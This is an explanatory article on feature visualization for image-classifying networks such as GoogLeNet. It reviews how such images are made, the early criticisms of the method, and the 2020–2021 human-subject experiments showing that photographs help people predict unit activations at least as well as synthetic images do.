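# Do feature visualizations help people predict what a neural network will do? The human-subject studies

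## Feature visualizations, dataset exemplars and how understanding is tested

Feature visualization is a method in interpretability, the field that tries to describe the inner workings of artificial neural networks in terms people can understand. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and a program generates an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The image, often a dense tangle of fur, eyes or stripes, is used to explain what the part responds to. For years researchers judged these images mostly by looking at them. Since 2020 they have also run controlled experiments in which people study the images and then predict what the network will do.

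### Units and activations

The first of these experiments used GoogLeNet (also known as Inception V1), a network trained to sort photographs into categories using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, a design explained in Kriegeskorte's (2015) review of deep networks as models of biological vision. An image enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many small detectors, which compare patches of their input with patterns of weights learned in training. The network applies each detector at every position, because a pattern worth detecting in one part of a photograph is probably worth detecting in the others. Each detector therefore produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values where its pattern occurs and low values elsewhere.

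Experimenters want one number per image, so they average the grid. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, call a whole channel a "unit", and its activation is this average. In symbols, the activation of channel z in layer n for an image I is

a(I) = (1/N) Σ layerₙ[x, y, z],

where the sum runs over all N positions (x, y) of the grid. Some writers also use "unit" for a single neuron, which is one position in the grid.

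Training, rather than an engineer, determines what a unit in the middle of a network responds to, so people have to find out afterwards. In GoogLeNet, according to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of the method, the layers follow a rough order in which early ones detect edges and later ones build textures from the edges, then patterns, then parts of objects. The easiest way to study a particular unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These photographs are the unit's dataset exemplars, which researchers also call natural images to distinguish them from synthetic ones.

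### Activation maximization

The alternative, activation maximization, is to build the image from scratch. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) trace this idea to work by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in 2009. They and others later tested the version from *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in the online journal Distill.

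The procedure turns the training of a network around. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The program starts with an image of random noise, runs it through the network and reads off the unit's activation. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the amount by which the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It shifts all the pixels a small step in that direction and starts again:

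Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + η ∇a(Iₜ),

with η as the step size. Olah and colleagues ran a refined form of this update for 2,560 steps per image.

Without added constraints, the procedure fails because it fills the image with fine-grained static that the unit responds to strongly but that means nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues linked this static to adversarial examples, which are images that make a network respond in ways no human viewer would expect, but said they did not fully understand why it forms. The solution is to add a regularizer, a rule that keeps the image closer to something natural. Some regularizers penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which removes static but also weakens real edges. Others move the image during optimization. The 2017 recipe shifts it at random by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and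 then shifts it again. These changes eliminate patterns that work only in one exact alignment of pixels but preserve features such as a snout. The recipe also represents the image as a sum of waves, scaled to equal energy, instead of separate pixels, which also seems to reduce the static.

The third family uses an added model that has learned what photographs look like. It produces the most realistic pictures, but viewers can't be sure which details come from the network under study and which from the added model. Olah and colleagues placed all these options on a single scale, from optimization with no regularizer, which produces static, to searching a dataset, which returns real photographs with all their incidental details. The makers of every published feature visualization chose a point between these two ends.

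A further difficulty is that optimization tends to deliver one extreme image, while a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. Olah and colleagues therefore optimized several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. For each image they computed a table G whose entry G[i, j] is the sum, over all positions, of channel i times channel j. The table records which channels are active together in the same places, a fair summary of the image's textures. The diversity term is then

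C = − Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b,

where cos is the cosine similarity, close to 1 when two images share the same mix of textures. The program maximizes this term together with the activation.

One of their units shows how the diversity term can help. The plain optimized image contained two eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer would have guessed that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The dataset exemplars were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. But the diversity term can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, to make the images differ.

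### The claims of 2017

Olah and colleagues argued that optimizing an image, though harder than searching a dataset, separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. They set dataset exemplars beside optimized images for four units and captioned the pairs with questions such as "Baseball—or stripes?" and "Animal faces—or snouts?". A unit whose top photographs all show baseballs might respond only to stripes. An optimized image starts from noise and gains only what raises the activation or what the regularizer allows, so stripes without a ball would suggest that the unit responds to the stripes.

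Zimmermann and colleagues later restated the argument using dogs as an example. Dog eyes usually appear in photographs with dog faces, so a viewer of exemplars can hardly tell whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. A synthetic image could show one without the other.

If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond, then someone who has studied them should predict the unit's behaviour better than someone who has studied photographs. Borowski and colleagues tested this in 2020 and found that people predicted better after studying photographs.

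In the 2017 article, Olah and colleagues used dataset exemplars to check what they had inferred from optimized images, as with the spoon. They also saw an advantage in exemplars, since a dataset contains images that activate a unit strongly, weakly and hardly at all. They expected feature visualization to be one building block among several. Zimmermann and colleagues note that it is common to view the two kinds of image side by side.

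They also published a case that fits badly with explaining units one by one, a unit in one of GoogLeNet's later layers that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah and others, calls such units polysemantic neurons, meaning neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and acknowledges that neural networks often contain them. A single picture of a cat would describe such a neuron accurately but very incompletely. Olah and colleagues had already inferred in 2017 that single neurons may be the wrong thing to interpret. Later researchers acted on this inference with sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

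### Early doubts

Some of the objections are older than the 2017 article. Kriegeskorte was writing about a different kind of picture, made by running the network's computation backwards from a particular photograph, but his two caveats also apply to feature visualizations. The first is that no image template can fully describe a unit deep in a network. If matching against a template were enough, vision would not need many layers. The second is that the units shown in publications are chosen because they look interpretable, and he wrote that similar units "may be the exception rather than the rule". The same concern applies to the 2017 article, which singled out some units as particularly interpretable.

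Another objection is that a unit's activation is a function of the image, and, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, describing a function generally requires more than its maxima. Borowski and colleagues note that, in practice, an image optimized for maximum activation may never show a feature that drives the unit to, say, 70% of that maximum.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), two researchers at Facebook, made the broadest criticism in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that the field relied too much on intuition, and that attractive pictures made the problem worse because a vivid image can make people feel they understand, whether or not it is faithful. They wrote that pictures of single neurons encourage three assumptions that researchers seldom check: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron does a clearly bounded part of the network's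 work, and that the neuron behaves like the network as a whole.

Their example of a misleading optimum, taken from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to random noise. An optimizer searching for this neuron's ideal input may return a plain grey square, which is a real optimum but looks unlike any input the neuron normally receives. This happens because images have so many dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each of them varies randomly around grey, the single most probable image is pure grey, yet practically every actual sample lies about 388 standard deviations (the square root of 150,528) away from it.

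Leavitt and Morcos used saliency maps as a cautionary example. These heatmaps mark which parts of an input mattered to a network's decision. Several kinds of map barely changed when experimenters replaced the network's weights with random ones, so the maps reflected the photograph much more than the network. Viewers still found them convincing. When other researchers tested whether saliency maps helped people predict a network's output, one study found no improvement and another found a weak one.

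They accepted intuition as a starting point but asked for hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is untestable, since nobody can say what would count against it. A strong version names an intervention and its expected result, such as that switching off the neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective those neurons were. For methods meant to inform people, they wanted controlled experiments with people.

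Olah and his co-authors instead thought researchers should study one network at length and make empirical claims about it that stand until someone falsifies them, which Borowski and colleagues describe as a natural-science approach. Both positions depend on claims that can fail. More recently, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal and mechanistic interpretability, which intervenes on a network's internals, does better by Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper still finds structural limits in these methods and calls for stable causal units, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for failure.

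### Prediction as a test of understanding

The experiments with people needed a task with right answers, and a suitable one already existed. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". They distinguished three kinds of test: tests with real users doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses; cheaper tests in which lay people do a simplified task; and proxies that involve no people. The simplified tasks they proposed included two kinds of simulation.

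In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. If the model mistakes a husky for a wolf, the correct prediction is "wolf". In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say how the input would have to change to produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they treat this ability as a sign that the person understands why the model produces its outputs.

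Feature visualization explains a unit in the middle of the network, so the experimenters asked people to predict the unit's activation instead of the model's final output. Borowski and colleagues adapted forward simulation this way, and believed theirs was the first study to test how well people predict intermediate activations. Zimmermann and colleagues started from counterfactual simulation and asked people to predict the effect of covering part of an image, but offered two possible changes instead of letting participants invent their own.

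Both teams used a forced-choice task, in which participants see two options, know that exactly one is right, and have to pick. This is a standard tool of psychophysics, the measurement of how perception depends on physical stimuli. If participants instead saw one photograph at a time and said whether it strongly activates the unit, a cautious person would say yes only when certain and an easygoing one would say yes most of the time, so two people with identical knowledge would get different scores. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias*, an appendix on the measurement of vision, explains that forced choice avoids this problem by making everyone adopt the same criterion.

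In the basic version, a participant studies a set of reference images for a unit and then sees two new photographs, the query images, only one of which strongly activates the unit. The participant picks the one that seems to belong with the references. The task requires no knowledge of machine learning. Zimmermann and colleagues simply told their participants that a machine "favored" certain images.

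(Confusingly, Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" for something else, a task in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. That records a preference, and a preference can't be wrong.)

### How to read a score

A participant who understands nothing still gets half the answers right, so raw percentages flatter the explanation. The usual correction imagines that the participant knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest, with a success rate of g. The share correct is then p = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

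k = (p − g)/(1 − g).

With two options and blind guessing, g is 50% and the formula reduces to 2p − 1. The table shows this value for three results from the first two experiments. The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), an alternative measure.

| Condition | Share correct | Chance-corrected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, natural reference images | 92% | 84% | 1.99 |
| Borowski and colleagues, synthetic reference images | 82% | 64% | 1.29 |
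| Zimmermann and colleagues, no reference images | 60% | 20% | 0.36 |

The correction doubles each score's distance from 50%. A ten-point gap between photographs and synthetic images becomes twenty points. The margins of error also double, from 4 points to 8 for the synthetic images.

The bottom row suggests that g is not always 50%. Those participants saw no explanation of the unit but still did better than chance, presumably because the query images contained clues. If people score 60% without help, g should be 60% in that experiment, and the apparent 20% of knowledge drops to zero. In the experiment of Borowski and colleagues, participants without reference images stayed close to 50%, so the simple formula is fair there.

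The phrase "knows 64% of the answers" should not be taken literally, because the correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess, and that model failed when psychologists tested it on perception. The National Academies appendix recommends measures from signal detection theory, which assumes that evidence comes in degrees. One such measure is d′, which for a two-way choice equals √2 × z(p), where p is the proportion correct and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. A d′ of 1 corresponds to about 76% correct. Chance-corrected accuracy puts the three conditions in the same order as d′ and is easier to read, so it is adequate for comparisons, though it does not count how many things a person understood.

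A high score means the explanation carried usable information about which of two images activates a unit more. Borowski and colleagues took their query images from the two ends of each unit's activation range to measure the best performance people could reach, and they warn that less extreme images might well give a different result. They also warn that the task can't show whether feature visualizations help with other jobs, such as comparing two networks.

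Predicting a unit's activation also doesn't show whether the unit matters. Leavitt and Morcos describe a language network with a famous "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked a text's sentiment. When other researchers removed the neuron, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. A person could have predicted the neuron's activation perfectly and still been wrong about the effect of removing it.

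A correct choice also doesn't show how the participant made it. When Borowski and colleagues reviewed their trials unit by unit, they were often surprised that people had picked the right image, and they could not explain why.

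## The 2020 experiment: synthetic images against natural ones

Borowski and colleagues at the University of Tübingen included photographs in their study as a simple baseline that feature visualizations should beat. They released the study in October 2020 and presented it in May 2021 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. In both of the study's experiments, one with 10 participants and one with 23, people predicted better from the photographs than from the feature visualizations, which surprised the team.

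### One trial

A participant sits in a darkened room and sees two query photographs in the middle of a screen. The nine reference images on the right activate a certain unit strongly, and the nine on the left activate it weakly. The reference images are either all synthetic or all natural. The participant chooses which query image also activates the unit strongly by clicking one of that image's three confidence ratings, from 1 for "not confident" to 3 for "very confident". There is no time limit. A green box then marks the correct image, and the next trial uses a different unit.

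Lay participants heard a simplified explanation, in which a computer program had favourite and non-favourite images and the participants had to spot another favourite. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues say they are really just asking which image in the middle is more similar to the ones on the right.

The team ran the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set through Inception V1, ranked them by each unit's activation, and took the natural reference and query images from the two ends of the ranking. They made the synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term, and minimized the unit's activation to get the weakly activating ones. They measured activations before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the images on the left push the unit well below zero.

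The team later found that, because of a bug in their selection code, they had used 110 photographs instead of the intended 200. The strongly activating query image always ranked between 91st and 110th for its unit, which is still within the top quarter of one per cent of the set. The bug affected the query images in the same way whichever references a participant saw, so it can hardly explain a difference between synthetic and natural references.

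To find an upper limit on how helpful the method can be, the team let participants take their time and showed them nine reference images of each kind, which people in a pilot study had preferred to four. To get a general result, they tested many units and showed different participants different photographs for the same unit.

The experiment included trials in which one query image was a copy of a reference image, to check that participants were paying attention. The ten-person group missed 2 of 180 such trials and the larger group missed 13 of 736, so inattention explains very few of the errors in the experiment.

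### Ten people and 45 units

All ten people in the smaller experiment were familiar with convolutional networks, and most also knew of feature visualization. They judged 45 units from the network's nine Inception modules, each of which has four parallel branches. The team drew one unit at random from each branch, which gave 36, and added nine that looked especially interpretable. Each participant judged every unit with synthetic references, with natural references and with none, and saw new query images each time.

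Participants chose correctly in 82% (±4) of trials with synthetic references and 92% (±2) with natural ones. Without references, they were correct close to 50% of the time. Their error rate with natural references was less than half that with synthetic ones, at 8% compared with 18%.

When participants answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references than with synthetic ones, and they chose the top confidence rating much more often. People can often improve their score on a perceptual task by taking longer, but the faster answers suggest that extra time doesn't explain the ten-point advantage of natural images.

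Participants chose correctly more often with photographs in most layers and branches. The early layers were no easier than the later ones, although the team had expected synthetic images to work well there. One early unit seemed to distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones. The photographs made this obvious, but the lines in the synthetic images ran in apparently random directions. Even so, seven of the ten participants chose correctly with the synthetic images, compared with eight with the photographs.

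The two hardest units gave opposite results. For a unit in one of the later middle layers, only four people were right with synthetic reference images and nine with natural ones. For a unit in the last module, nine were right with synthetic images and four with natural ones. With only ten answers per unit, luck could have affected these results a lot, but the second case suggests that a feature visualization can sometimes explain a particular unit better than natural images do, even though natural images work better on average.

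The team found that the reference images for easy units mostly showed clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs against humans or round things against angular ones. Hard units tended to have very varied reference images, or a common element that people have no word for. Some had contradictory reference images. In one trial, the correct photograph showed a frog. The strongly activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colours, but the weakly activating ones contained eyes and limb-like shapes, so both sets fit a frog.

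The team suspected that the method was partly responsible for their result. They had used its standard settings for every layer, and they thought these settings and the diversity term might both have made the images worse than necessary. Their result therefore concerns the method as its developers published it, applied to one network. Later studies tested other networks.

### Fewer reference images

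The 23-person experiment varied how many reference images people saw. Publications often show a single optimized image per unit, so a score based on 18 references may overstate how much a reader learns from that image. The team showed either strongly activating images alone or both strongly and weakly activating ones, with one or nine images of each kind, which gave four ways of presenting a unit. They divided 80 randomly chosen units into four sets and rotated the sets among participants so that no presentation always got the easier units. For each presentation, each person answered 20 main trials with synthetic images and 20 with natural ones, 160 in all.

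Participants did better with natural images than with synthetic ones in all four presentations. The table gives the results for the fullest and sparsest presentations, along with the result of the ten-person experiment. The chance-corrected values are 2p − 1.

| Participants and reference images | Synthetic | Natural | Chance-corrected, synthetic | Chance-corrected, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
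| 10 people; nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% | 64% | 84% |
| 23 people; nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% | 44% | 82% |
| 23 people; one strong | 64% | 73% | 28% | 46% |

(In the abstract, Borowski and colleagues give 65% instead of 64% for a single synthetic image. The margin of error is 5 points, so nothing depends on this.)

A single feature visualization thus helps only a little. Going from one image to the full set of 18 raised the score by 18 points for photographs but only 8 for synthetic images. More photographs probably help because people can rule out details that appear in only one of them, such as a lawn or a person's hand. Synthetic images have fewer such details, and the diversity term can introduce new ones. This would explain the difference, although the experiment doesn't test it.

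In the fullest presentation, the score for natural images was almost the same as before, while the score for synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. Borowski and colleagues treat the larger experiment as a replication and do not discuss this drop, which is as large as the original gap between the two kinds of image. Any of three changes could have contributed: more than half of the participants were now lay people, none of the units were hand-picked, and people had 20 trials with each presentation instead of 45 with a single one. The advantage of natural images is well supported, but its size is uncertain, since in the fullest presentation it was 10 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second. Zimmermann and colleagues later found the same order when they repeated part of the test online with 260 people.

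Weakly activating images were also useful. Three participants stressed how much they had relied on them, and a few described working by elimination. Once they had matched one query image to the weakly activating images on the left side of the screen, they knew the other was the answer. Participants can answer correctly this way without working out what strongly activates the unit.

### Experts and lay participants

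The larger experiment included 10 experts, who knew or had worked with convolutional networks, and 13 lay participants. The team expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference. Both groups scored higher with natural images, by about the same margin. Borowski and colleagues concluded that people don't need extensive experience with these networks to do well in the task, and that future studies might recruit larger numbers of lay people instead of experts. Zimmermann and colleagues cited this result a year later when they moved their own experiments online.

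The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a large one, because the groups were small. The team's analysis gave F(1,21) = 0.6 with p = 0.44. F compares the difference between the groups with the scatter of individual scores within them. For two groups, its square root, here about 0.77, is the difference measured in standard errors. A 95% confidence interval extends 2.08 standard errors to either side, from −1.3 to +2.9. With groups of 13 and 10, one standard error is √(1/13 + 1/10) = 0.42 standard deviations. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about half a standard deviation in one direction to 1.2 in the other, and 1.2 is very large by the usual conventions for effect sizes.

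An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations between experts and non-experts. That gap looks smaller in percentage points, because participants' scores did not differ much. For synthetic images in the fullest presentation, the 4-point margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 10 points between participants, so the detectable gap is about 12 points. Scores averaged over all 160 trials vary less, but chance alone still produces a spread of roughly 3.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an overall gap of four or five points. The result makes a very large expert advantage unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

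The same 23 people were enough to show the effect of the reference images clearly (F(1,21) = 230). Every participant saw both synthetic and natural references, so the team could compare each person's results across the two conditions, and differences between people in eyesight, patience or talent cancelled out. The experts and lay participants were different people, so those differences could still affect the comparison of expertise.

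The team also grouped the experts by how well they knew feature visualization. Scores with synthetic images fell with expertise in the smaller experiment and rose with it in the larger one, but some groups had only one person, so neither trend means much. Experts with a background in computational neuroscience, where researchers make similar images to maximally excite neurons in monkeys and rodents, did about as well as those from machine learning.

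More participants would make the estimate more precise, but the task would still give experts little opportunity to use their knowledge. Participants compared pictures, and the experimenter explained the task to each of them in person and made sure they understood it. They also received feedback on the trials, which lay participants in particular said had helped them learn new strategies. The finding supports using lay people in experiments of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a lay person who comes across a feature visualization alone, without instructions or corrections, gets as much from it as a researcher does.

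### Hand-picked and random units

Kriegeskorte had worried that the units shown in publications are exceptions that happen to look interpretable. The ten-person experiment allowed a first check of this, because nine of its 45 units were hand-picked. The team took most of these nine from the overview that accompanies the 2017 article. The overview had no suitable units for the last two modules, so the team chose those themselves.

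People did slightly better on the hand-picked units. The paper's main text reports that the difference was not significant when natural images (p = 0.59) and synthetic ones (p = 0.18) were tested separately. In the appendix, the team combined both kinds of reference image in one analysis, and the difference was significant (p = 0.035). They concluded that hand-picking has at most a small effect.

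That seems a fair summary, but ten people and nine hand-picked units are too few to show exactly how small the difference is. The comparison is also imperfect because all nine came from the pooling branch, while the random units came from all four branches. The results on the random units address Kriegeskorte's worry more directly. Those units made up four-fifths of the total, so even with a perfect score on the hand-picked units, participants would have needed to get about 78% of the others right to average 82%. Most randomly chosen units in this network are therefore not hopeless to interpret, at least when the question is about extreme images.

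### Ratings of intuitiveness

Before the main trials, participants saw synthetic images for three units, alongside photographs that activated the same units. For each unit, they moved a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitive they found the synthetic images as an explanation of the photographs. All three units came from the hand-picked overview, which should have favoured high ratings.

The ratings varied widely between participants, and their averages were close to neutral. The larger group rated the same three units again after the experiment, and ratings improved significantly for only one. In conversations afterwards, participants described some of the synthetic images as intuitive and said that others matched no concept they knew. A few found the images exhausting to interpret. Four said that their first gut feeling about the images was more reliable than a longer look.

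People can evidently get useful information from images they don't find particularly intuitive. Borowski and colleagues compare their ratings with those of Hase and Bansal, who tested explanations of models for text and tables and also found that opinions varied widely on how helpful an explanation was. In that study, the opinions did not predict how well people performed. Borowski and colleagues did not collect the same slider ratings for photographs as explanations, so the neutral averages can't show that people prefer photographs. The confidence ratings in the main trials are closer to a comparison, and they clearly favoured photographs.

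### Is the comparison fair?

One objection is that the test favours photographs. The query images are photographs, so natural references resemble them in things like lighting, backgrounds and whole objects, while synthetic references do not. Participants who have studied synthetic images must first work out how the features in them would look in a photograph, instead of simply finding a tenth photograph that belongs with the nine they have seen.

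Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that people explain a network mainly to understand how its units behave on natural inputs, so a test should use natural inputs. They also drew on the 2017 argument for optimized images. If such images show more precisely what a unit responds to, the added precision should help with photographs too, but in this experiment it did not.

The first answer is convincing for practical use. The team could have removed the advantage by using synthetic query images, and synthetic references might well have done better then, but hardly anyone needs to predict how a network responds to optimized images. If people have to translate an explanation before they can use it, that extra effort is a drawback of the explanation.

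The second answer is weaker, because a more precise idea of the unit would help in only a few of the test's trials. Suppose that the "Baseball—or stripes?" unit from the 2017 article responds to stripes, and that one person has learned this from the optimized image while another has seen photographs and thinks the unit detects baseballs. Both now look at two query images from opposite ends of the ranking. One shows a baseball with its stripes, the other shows neither, and both people choose correctly. An experimenter could tell them apart with images that show the ball or the stripes alone, but photographs from the ends of the ranking rarely do. Some of the 92% may therefore be right answers based on a wrong idea of the unit.

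Participants might even have matched photographs by category, such as a dog with other dogs, without noticing anything about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this in their follow-up, which used 18 of the same units, and found that the reference photographs rarely had the same ImageNet label as the query image. Participants therefore can't have relied on matching photographs that shared a label. But ImageNet's labels are narrow, with separate ones for many breeds of dog, so two photographs can have different labels and still show much the same thing.

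The synthetic images also activated their units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once an image activated its unit as strongly as a photograph. The resulting images had low contrast and hardly any recognizable content, so they did not make the comparison fairer. A feature visualization apparently has to activate a unit far beyond its normal range before people can recognize anything in the image, and at that level the unit may be responding to something other than what it responds to in photographs.

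Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) later found some evidence for this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They compared how Inception V1 processes photographs of a category and the synthetic image for that category. They recorded the activations in every layer and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images stayed near 0, so the image for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

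If synthetic images activate a unit through an unusual path in the network, what people learn from them may not apply to photographs, and the lower score reflects a weakness of the images rather than an unfair test. This explanation of the 2020 result is plausible but not established. Geirhos and colleagues examined synthetic images for units in the final layer, each of which stands for one category, while Borowski and colleagues tested units in the middle of the network. The two papers are also not independent, since Geirhos, Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel worked on both.

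Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who developed the method, appear to have published no reply, though two of them were in contact with the critics. Borowski and colleagues thank Olah for clarifications, Zimmermann and colleagues thank Schubert for technical details, and Geirhos and colleagues thank Olah for discussions and feedback. These acknowledgements don't show that the developers accepted the conclusions. The two sides do give similar practical advice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining feature visualizations with other methods, including dataset exemplars, and note that Olah and his co-authors had recommended the same. The 2020 experiment did not test such a combination, because participants saw either synthetic or natural references, never both.

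According to Zimmermann and colleagues, several comments on the paper from reviewers and audiences led to the next experiment. Its query images were partly covered photographs, so someone who had mistaken stripes for baseballs could answer incorrectly.

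## The 2021 experiment: predicting the effect of covering part of an image

By 2020 the claim that synthetic images isolate causes had become stronger. In *Zoom In*, Olah and his co-authors write that optimizing an image for a unit that responds to curves "establishes a causal link", because everything in the image is there to make the unit respond more. Borowski and colleagues' experiment did not test this claim, because participants could often choose correctly without knowing which part of a photograph mattered to the unit.

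Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that people who know what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict what happens when that cause disappears. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, covering the head in a photograph should lower the activation a lot, while covering the lawn should hardly change it. They presented a test of this idea in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. On their project page, they say that comments from Olah and others on the earlier paper prompted the new one.

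### One photograph, two patches

Each trial starts with one of the 20 photographs, out of about 600,000 from ImageNet, that activate a unit most strongly. A program covers part of the photograph with a patch of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath, and finds the patch positions that give the lowest and highest activation. The participant sees the original photograph with these two covered versions below it, and reference images on the left. The participant then tries to click on the covered version that activates the unit more.

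Both versions show the same scene, so participants can no longer succeed by matching whole photographs. Someone who thinks a unit responds to baseballs when it actually responds to stripes will choose wrongly if the stripes are on a player's sleeve. But if the stripes are on the ball and the other patch covers some grass, they will still choose correctly. Such easy contrasts are probably common, because the program looks for the patch positions that lower the unit's response the most and the least. The task therefore mainly tests whether people can find the region that matters, and only sometimes whether they know why it matters.

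A photograph with a grey or brown square in it is also an unusual input, and the network might process it abnormally. To check, the team compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering part of each image, and the two sets overlapped for 97.8% of the images. This criterion is lenient and concerns the network's final output, not the unit, but the result makes a general disruption unlikely.

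### The five conditions

The team tested 18 units, two from each of the network's nine Inception modules. For each unit, participants saw nine strongly activating reference images but no weakly activating ones, which some participants in 2020 had relied on.

One group saw nine synthetic images, made with the 2017 method and its diversity term. Another saw nine natural images, the photographs that ranked just below the query images for that unit.

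A third group saw five natural images and four synthetic ones. *Zoom In* calls this combination already quite a strong argument about what a unit does, because synthetic images show what causes the unit to activate and photographs show how it behaves in practice. Borowski and colleagues had also suggested testing whether the two kinds of image work better together than alone.

For the blurred condition, the team took the photographs from the natural condition and blurred everything except one square, the same size as the patch. A program chose the square that gave the highest activation when only that square stayed sharp. Participants could therefore see which region the unit responded to most in nine photographs, and then had to find the corresponding region in a tenth. The explanation was almost the reverse of the task, since it kept a square visible instead of covering it.

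The last group saw no reference images and had to choose from the query images alone.

### Online participants and two experts

The team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. Of the 323 people who took part, the team analysed data from 250, with 50 in each condition. Each person completed 18 main trials, one per unit, and received no feedback on them. The experiment used ten sets of query images, and five people in each condition judged each set.

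Before the main trials, participants worked through an example with a bird, a dog and a patch on each. They then practised in blocks of four trials, with feedback, until they got a whole block right. Three very easy "catch" trials were hidden among the main ones. The team had fixed its exclusion rules in advance, and discarded anyone who

- needed more than five practice blocks,
- got more than one catch trial wrong,
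- always chose the same side,
- spent less than 20 seconds on the instructions, or
- took less than 90 seconds or more than 15 minutes overall.

The rules were looser for the group without references. Those participants did not need a perfect practice block, since the right answer isn't obvious without references, and their minimum times were shorter. This matters for comparing the groups, because looser rules would let more guessers through. Someone who guesses every answer has a 28% chance of a perfect practice block within five attempts and a 50% chance of passing the catch trials, so about one guesser in seven would meet both requirements. Half would pass in the group without references, where the practice requirement did not apply.

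The two first authors, Zimmermann and Borowski, also answered every trial in every condition to estimate the best that people could do. They first labelled the main object in each photograph, then did the task without references. Next they used synthetic and natural references, with one author starting with synthetic and the other with natural, then mixed references and finally blurred ones. Because they saw the same photographs many times, familiarity could have raised their scores in the later conditions.

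### The scores

The table gives the results from the published version of the paper by Zimmermann and colleagues. The margins are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Online participants | The two authors | Time per trial, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (±3) | 62% (±3) | 3.9 s |
| Synthetic | 67% (±4) | 69% (±5) | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67% (±3) | 73% (±3) | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67% (±3) | 68% (±4) | 7.8 s |
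| Blurred | 66% (±3) | 70% (±4) | 9.0 s |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images. Its results section and the earlier abstract on the project page both give 67%, and the team doesn't explain the difference. Nothing depends on it.)

Reference images of any kind raised the online score by a statistically significant six or seven percentage points, or about one extra correct answer in 18 trials. If 60% is the success rate without useful information, the chance-corrected accuracy for synthetic images is (0.67 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 18%. The chance-corrected accuracy in the ten-person experiment of 2020 was 64%.

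The four kinds of reference image did not differ significantly from one another. The margin of error for the difference between synthetic and natural images is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, so either kind could be better by up to about five points. A small advantage for synthetic images is therefore possible, but a large one would have shown up in the results.

The gain over no references also has a margin of about five points. It may be inflated, since the looser rules for the group without references could have let in more people who were guessing. The authors, who were certainly not guessing, scored only two points more than the online group when neither had references, which suggests that any inflation was small.

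Mixing synthetic images with photographs brought no benefit. The test was somewhat unfavourable to the combination, because the synthetic images replaced four of the photographs instead of being added to them. Researchers who use both also usually have more time and can look at as many images of each kind as they like. Still, the result gives no evidence that synthetic images provide anything photographs lack.

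### The 2020 test repeated online

To test whether online participants are worse at using reference images than people in a laboratory, the team repeated part of the 2020 experiment on Mechanical Turk, with two different photographs as query images. They used nine units and gave 130 people natural references and another 130 synthetic ones. They chose these numbers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

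Participants chose correctly in 84% (±3) of trials with natural references and 65% (±3) with synthetic ones. The 19-point gap was about twice as large as in the ten-person experiment, so online participants can make good use of photographs.

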